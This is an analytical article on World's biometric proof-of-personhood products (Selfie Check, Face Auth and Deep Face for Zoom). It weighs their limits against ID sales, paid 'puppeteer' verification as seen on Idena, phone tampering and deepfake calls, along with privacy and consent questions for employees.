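Selfie Check's advantage is that it requires no trip, document or special hardware. At the launch, Shorr called it "really, really compelling for specific use cases", and the developer guide recommends it for adding friction and deterring bots. Suitable uses would include a free trial, a comment form or a poll with no stakes.

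The partners World has promoted most want stronger verification than a selfie. According to Worldcoin Foundation's *The New World ID* (2026), the press release that followed the launch, Tinder users get their human badge by visiting an Orb, and Zoom's check starts from a photo taken at one. The release doesn't mention Selfie Check. Docusign and others can still accept a selfie, since each company chooses its own level of verification. World's October 2026 tools for banks also include liveness checks, according to Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026).

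Tinder's choice makes commercial sense because it already scans its users' faces. A second selfie from World would add little, but the Orb provides evidence that Tinder can't collect itself. Selfie Check should appeal more to smaller services that have no face scan and don't want to store photos.

The selfie check is poorly suited to the danger Blania talks about most, AI accounts that spend months earning trust on social networks. A selfie at sign-up is weak evidence of who, or what, writes the later posts. If the network asked for a new selfie every month, someone running 1,000 such accounts would pay $12,000 a year at $1 per successful fake, enough to put off many spammers. At two cents per fake, they would pay $240. If AI forgery improves as Blania and Sada expect, the price will move towards two cents.

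## Face authentication tied to an Orb enrollment

A selfie check shows that someone was probably present. An Orb scan establishes that a unique person enrolled on a particular day, but after that the proof comes from a key on a phone, and anyone who can unlock the app can use that key. World addresses this with Face Auth, which compares a new selfie with the face image the Orb took at enrollment.

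### The trade in World IDs

Reports of people selling their World IDs appeared in May 2023, before World launched its token. Haig's *Worldcoin Pilots ‘Face Auth’ Account Verification To Prevent Fraud* says that groups in China, where the project did not operate, offered people $30 to register their World ID in the buyer's copy of World App instead of their own. The sellers lived in Cambodia, Kenya and other countries, according to CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges*.

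Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* described the black-market goods as iris scans, but Worldcoin said the main problem was the sale of verified World IDs. An ID is more useful to a buyer than a picture of an iris because it comes from a genuine scan, so the buyer doesn't have to fool an Orb. The company told Haig's publication that it knew of only "a few hundred instances" among more than 1.7 million sign-ups. The true number may be higher, because a sold ID produces the same proofs as one its owner still holds.

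In August 2024, police in Singapore arrested four men and a woman suspected of buying Worldcoin accounts and seized more than 200 phones. The suspected offense was running a payment service without a license, which carries up to three years in prison. Singapore Police Force's *Four men and one woman arrested for suspected involvement* (2024) warned that people who sell an account are liable if the buyer uses it for crime. A month later, The Star's *Seven under Singapore police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts* (2024) reported that seven people were under investigation.

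The pseudonymous blockchain investigator ZachXBT argues that the black market has weakened the project's original goal, according to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*. The company also cited stolen phones as a reason for Face Auth, but the published numbers cover sales. Rentals would be even harder to count, since the owner may never give up the phone.

### How Face Auth works

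World first promised the feature to apps as a level called Orb+. Worldcoin's *Introducing World ID 2.0* (2023) compared it to a bouncer checking the picture on a student card, where a librarian would only glance at the card. Apps would "soon" be able to ask for the stricter check. The pilot began nine months later, on September 19, 2024, under the name Face Auth.

It works in four steps:

1. At enrollment, the Orb signs its photograph of the person's face, so that software can later confirm that an Orb took it.
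2. The image goes to the user's phone in encrypted form. World calls this arrangement Personal Custody.
3. When an app asks for Face Auth, the user takes a selfie in World App.
4. The phone compares the selfie with the stored image. If they match, the user can go on with the login or payment. The app that asked learns the result and gets neither picture.

Worldcoin (2024) says that neither it nor Tools for Humanity has access to the data. The phone compares the selfie with only one stored face, so false matches don't build up as they would in a search among billions of people.

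Face Auth is harder for a buyer to get around than a phone's own face unlock. The buyer can register a new face on the phone but cannot produce an Orb's signature for a picture of their own face.

Face Auth supplements an Orb scan but cannot replace it. It feels much like Selfie Check to the user, but someone with only a passport or selfie credential has no Orb image to compare with. Some early Orb users may not have one either. World's 2023 white paper, in the chapter that WorldDAO's *World ID* reproduces, requires users to keep their own face image to use the feature. People who enrolled before Personal Custody and have no saved image would therefore need another scan.

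### Deep Face

Blania told Bankless that being a verified human is often not enough, because people also need to prove things about themselves. He gave the examples of a dating profile, a Zoom call and a single message. On a dating profile, the signed Orb image can show that the account belongs to the person in the picture. For a message, if a Tinder match suggests meeting in person, the other user could ask "Is that really you?", and the match would have to pass a face check on their phone to confirm it. He said fake profiles are a big problem on Tinder, where scammers start by asking for phone numbers or gift cards and sometimes lure people to dates to rob them.

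Deep Face is the version for video calls. In a mid-2025 pilot, anyone with World App could send a request, but only someone with a World ID could answer it. The signed Orb image, a live selfie and a frame from the video call all have to match.

The selfie must match the Orb image, so a thief who has the owner's phone fails. The video frame must match too, which stops an owner who takes a genuine selfie while showing a computer-generated face on the call.

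The check does not establish anyone's name or job. A fraudster with his own World ID could join a call as "Chief Financial Officer", show his own face and pass. But he could not pass while showing the real CFO's face, because it would not match his Orb image. Deep Face therefore protects people who know what the CFO looks like much better than it protects a new employee who has never met her. In Nusca's newsletter for Fortune, the journalist Jeff John Roberts writes that the badge signals that people are who they claim to be, but this is true only if someone has also connected the face or the Zoom account to a known person. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* also notes that the Orb is not an identity provider.

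### Zoom and the banks

Zoom (2026) announced the integration on April 17. A host can turn on a waiting room that admits only people who pass the check, and participants can ask one another to take the check during the call. Those who pass get a badge on their video tile. Zoom says that neither it nor the other participants receive personal data. Zoom and its business customers receive confirmation that the participant is human and matches their enrollment.

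Zoom opened a beta in May, and the feature became generally available to enterprise customers on October 18. Citing the product's help pages, Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that one check keeps the badge active on a Zoom account for 24 hours. Employers can extend this to 30 days.

That setting matters for security. With a 30-day badge, someone who took over an employee's Zoom account a week after the check might be able to show a generated face with a valid badge beside it. For a large payment, a company should ask for a new check during the call instead of relying on the badge. World cites the engineering firm Arup, where an employee transferred $25.6 million in 2024 after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake. A new check would probably have exposed them, but only if the employee had known to ask for one.

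Blania presented the Zoom product at Money20/20, a financial technology conference in Las Vegas, as part of an offer called World ID for banking and finance. FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026) lists three existing products in the offer: the World ID app, World ID for Zoom and AgentKit, which covers dealings that involve AI agents. The company wants financial firms to use them internally and with customers.

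World names five initial design partners for the Zoom product, and two of them have a financial interest in its success, one through an affiliate.

| Design partner | WLD purchases reported by Torpey |
|---|---|
| Bain Capital | Its crypto arm joined sales of $135 million (May 2025) and $52.5 million (July 2026) |
| Pantera Capital | Led the July 2026 sale |
| VanEck Funds | None |
| OpenExchange | None |
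| Outtake | None |

The investments make adoption by Bain and Pantera weaker evidence of demand, though they do not show that the product is bad. World named no bank as a customer.

### Paying the owner to take the selfie

Face Auth works well against someone who has only a stolen phone or a bought account. It works less well if the buyer keeps paying the person who enrolled. That person can take a selfie whenever an app requires one, then let someone else, or a program, use the account.

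This has already happened on another network. Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, tried to give each person one account, one vote and an equal reward. *Compressed to 0*, by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, studies its records up to May 2022. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, so the paper is partly an insider's account of how the project went wrong.

Idena used puzzles instead of biometrics. Every one to three weeks, all users had to log in at the same moment and solve six picture puzzles in two minutes. The puzzles kept out bots, and the common start time kept nearly everyone to a single account. Idena also discouraged people from selling accounts by locking up 20% of what each account earned. Withdrawing that money destroyed the account's verified status, so a seller could take the buyer's money, withdraw the locked funds and leave the buyer with an unverified account.

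Operators responded by paying people to solve the puzzles. They kept the secret keys themselves, so they controlled the accounts and collected the rewards. The study calls these operators "puppeteers". One in Russia said he had found more than 500 people willing to do it. An account earned roughly $2 to $14 per session, which was enough to pay local wages in Russia or Indonesia and leave a profit.

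In March 2021 Idena let accounts join pools openly, which made the pools easier to study. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever exceeded 100 accounts. They found signs in every pool that an outsider held the keys, such as many accounts acting at the same moment and money flowing only to the operator. Payments between pools suggested that 23 entities ran them. By May 2022, these 23 controlled at least 40% of accounts and about 48% of rewards. The three largest had 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards.

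The 40% figure is partly inferred. Blockchain records show who moved money, but people who willingly hand their keys to a trusted manager leave the same traces as people who don't know what a key is. Ohlhaver and colleagues reason that someone would have advertised or complained about ordinary management services, and they found neither advertisements nor complaints. Operators with about 14% of accounts admitted to paying participants. But the study left out 84 medium-sized pools, many of which may have worked the same way.

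Idena was also tiny, with 15,778 accounts at its peak, so its share of puppets is a poor guide to World's. The order of events is more informative, because puppeteering spread after Idena had made selling accounts unattractive. Ohlhaver and colleagues warn that a trade in accounts may be a precursor to puppeteering. If Face Auth makes bought World IDs useless, buyers have a reason to start paying people to verify on their behalf.

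Idena announced its sessions in advance, so an operator could gather hundreds of people for a few minutes. Renting would be more awkward on World if an app asked for Face Auth at random times, because the operator would have to keep everyone on call. But at the study's median wage for Indonesia, $0.72 an hour, a one-minute selfie would cost just over a cent. Most of the operator's cost would be in finding people and keeping them available, and an app that asked for Face Auth once a year would add little to it.

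World also has a partial equivalent of Idena's locked funds. Someone who has sold or rented out an ID can go to an Orb and reset it, which makes the old one expire, so any buyer risks being left with an expired ID. That risk is smaller if the seller lives far from an Orb or doesn't know that a reset is possible. Idena put warnings on its puzzles to alert people whom operators were using, but they had little effect.

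How much this matters depends on the app. Hired owners would be useful for collecting tokens, voting in polls or running the anonymous social media accounts that worry Blania. They would be little help in impersonating an executive on Zoom, because their own faces would have to appear on the screen. The white paper says its defenses cannot fully prevent collusion, such as bribing people to vote a certain way.

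### Trusting the phone

An attacker with technical skills may not need the owner. The Orb's signature confirms where the stored image came from, but not that the phone made the comparison. Someone who controls the phone could try to alter the app so that it always reports a match, or feed it a generated video of the owner. A buyer who got past the encryption might even be able to model the fake on the Orb's high-resolution photograph.

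Because of such risks, the white paper recommends using face authentication only for "applications with lower stakes". For important transactions, it proposes that people return to an Orb for an iris check, which it compares to visiting a bank or notary. It also mentions research into cryptographic proofs that the phone ran the right face-matching software.

Zoom, by contrast, promotes Deep Face for financial approvals, medical consultations and executive decisions. The video frame makes an attack harder than it was in the 2023 design, and World may have improved the phone software since then. But the selfie still comes from the user's phone, and under World's earlier advice, such a check alone would not be enough for a multimillion-dollar transfer. Zoom presents Deep Face as an addition to other protections, including its own deepfake detection.

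Matt Moynahan, chief executive of GetReal Security, objects to the system as a whole. His company also works on deepfake impersonation, so he has a commercial reason to criticize World. In a blog post quoted by Biometric Update, he said World ID depends on special hardware, uses only one type of biometric and can check people at only one point in time. He also argued that a bank faces different threats than "a 19-year-old in Nairobi signing up for $40 in tokens".

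World replied that the April 2026 upgrade, World ID 4.0, made the system suitable for companies. An ID can now have several keys and no longer depends on a single device, companies can replace a compromised key, and apps can confirm that the same person is still present during a session. The upgrade answers part of Moynahan's complaint about one-time checks, though a badge that lasts 30 days somewhat supports it. The upgrade does not answer the complaint about hardware, since every user still has to visit an Orb. His remark about Nairobi is his weakest point, because where a network found its first users is little evidence of whether its checks work.

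### Faces and employers

Deep Face attaches a supposedly anonymous ID to a face that everyone on the call can see. Zoom users are rarely anonymous anyway, and the different nullifiers still prevent Zoom from matching an employee to a forum account. However, colleagues can see from the badge that the person has been to an Orb. The phone also now holds a picture of its owner, so anyone who managed to decrypt the picture could tell whose World ID it was.

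Sada responds to privacy concerns by saying that "you don't have to give Sam or any of us your photo" and that anyone can inspect the code. He compares public reaction to the Orb with the early distrust of Apple's Touch ID. His answer covers what the company collects, but not what colleagues or someone holding the phone can learn.

It also leaves open whether employees can refuse. The sales material that Torpey quotes offers employers to "set up an Orb at your office". Kenya's High Court ruled in May 2025 that Worldcoin had obtained consent through inducement by handing out tokens, and in October 2025 the Philippine privacy commission called such rewards "undue influence". If about $50 in tokens can make consent invalid, consent given at an employer's request is at least as doubtful. Roberts notes that companies can limit the check to sensitive calls, but that would help little if an employee's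 job consists of such calls. An employer could offer an alternative, such as calling the person back on a known number.

### Lost phones and failed matches

Someone who loses their phone can restore their World ID from a backup. If they have no backup, they can have the ID reissued at an Orb without a password. Reissuing restores only the World ID, so the wallet, any money in it and other credentials, such as a passport, need their own backup.

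In the original design, reissuing could also change the user's nullifiers. A forum would then treat a returning member as new, and a shop might give the same person a second welcome bonus. The newer account system should reduce this problem because nullifiers depend on the user's place in the registry, which can stay the same when the key changes.

The rightful owner can also fail the match, for example after an injury or surgery, or because of bad light. Worldcoin's announcement of Face Auth explains only what happens when the images match. Trying again would solve bad light. If the face has changed, the surest remedy would be an iris check and a new photograph at an Orb, which is easy at a firm with an Orb in the office but difficult for someone whose nearest one is in another country.

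Even a 1% false rejection rate would be noticeable in a large company. If 1,000 employees each verified once a day, about ten checks would wrongly fail every working day. With a 30-day badge, about ten would fail each month. Employers therefore have a practical reason to choose the longer setting, although it leaves more time for someone to misuse a badge.
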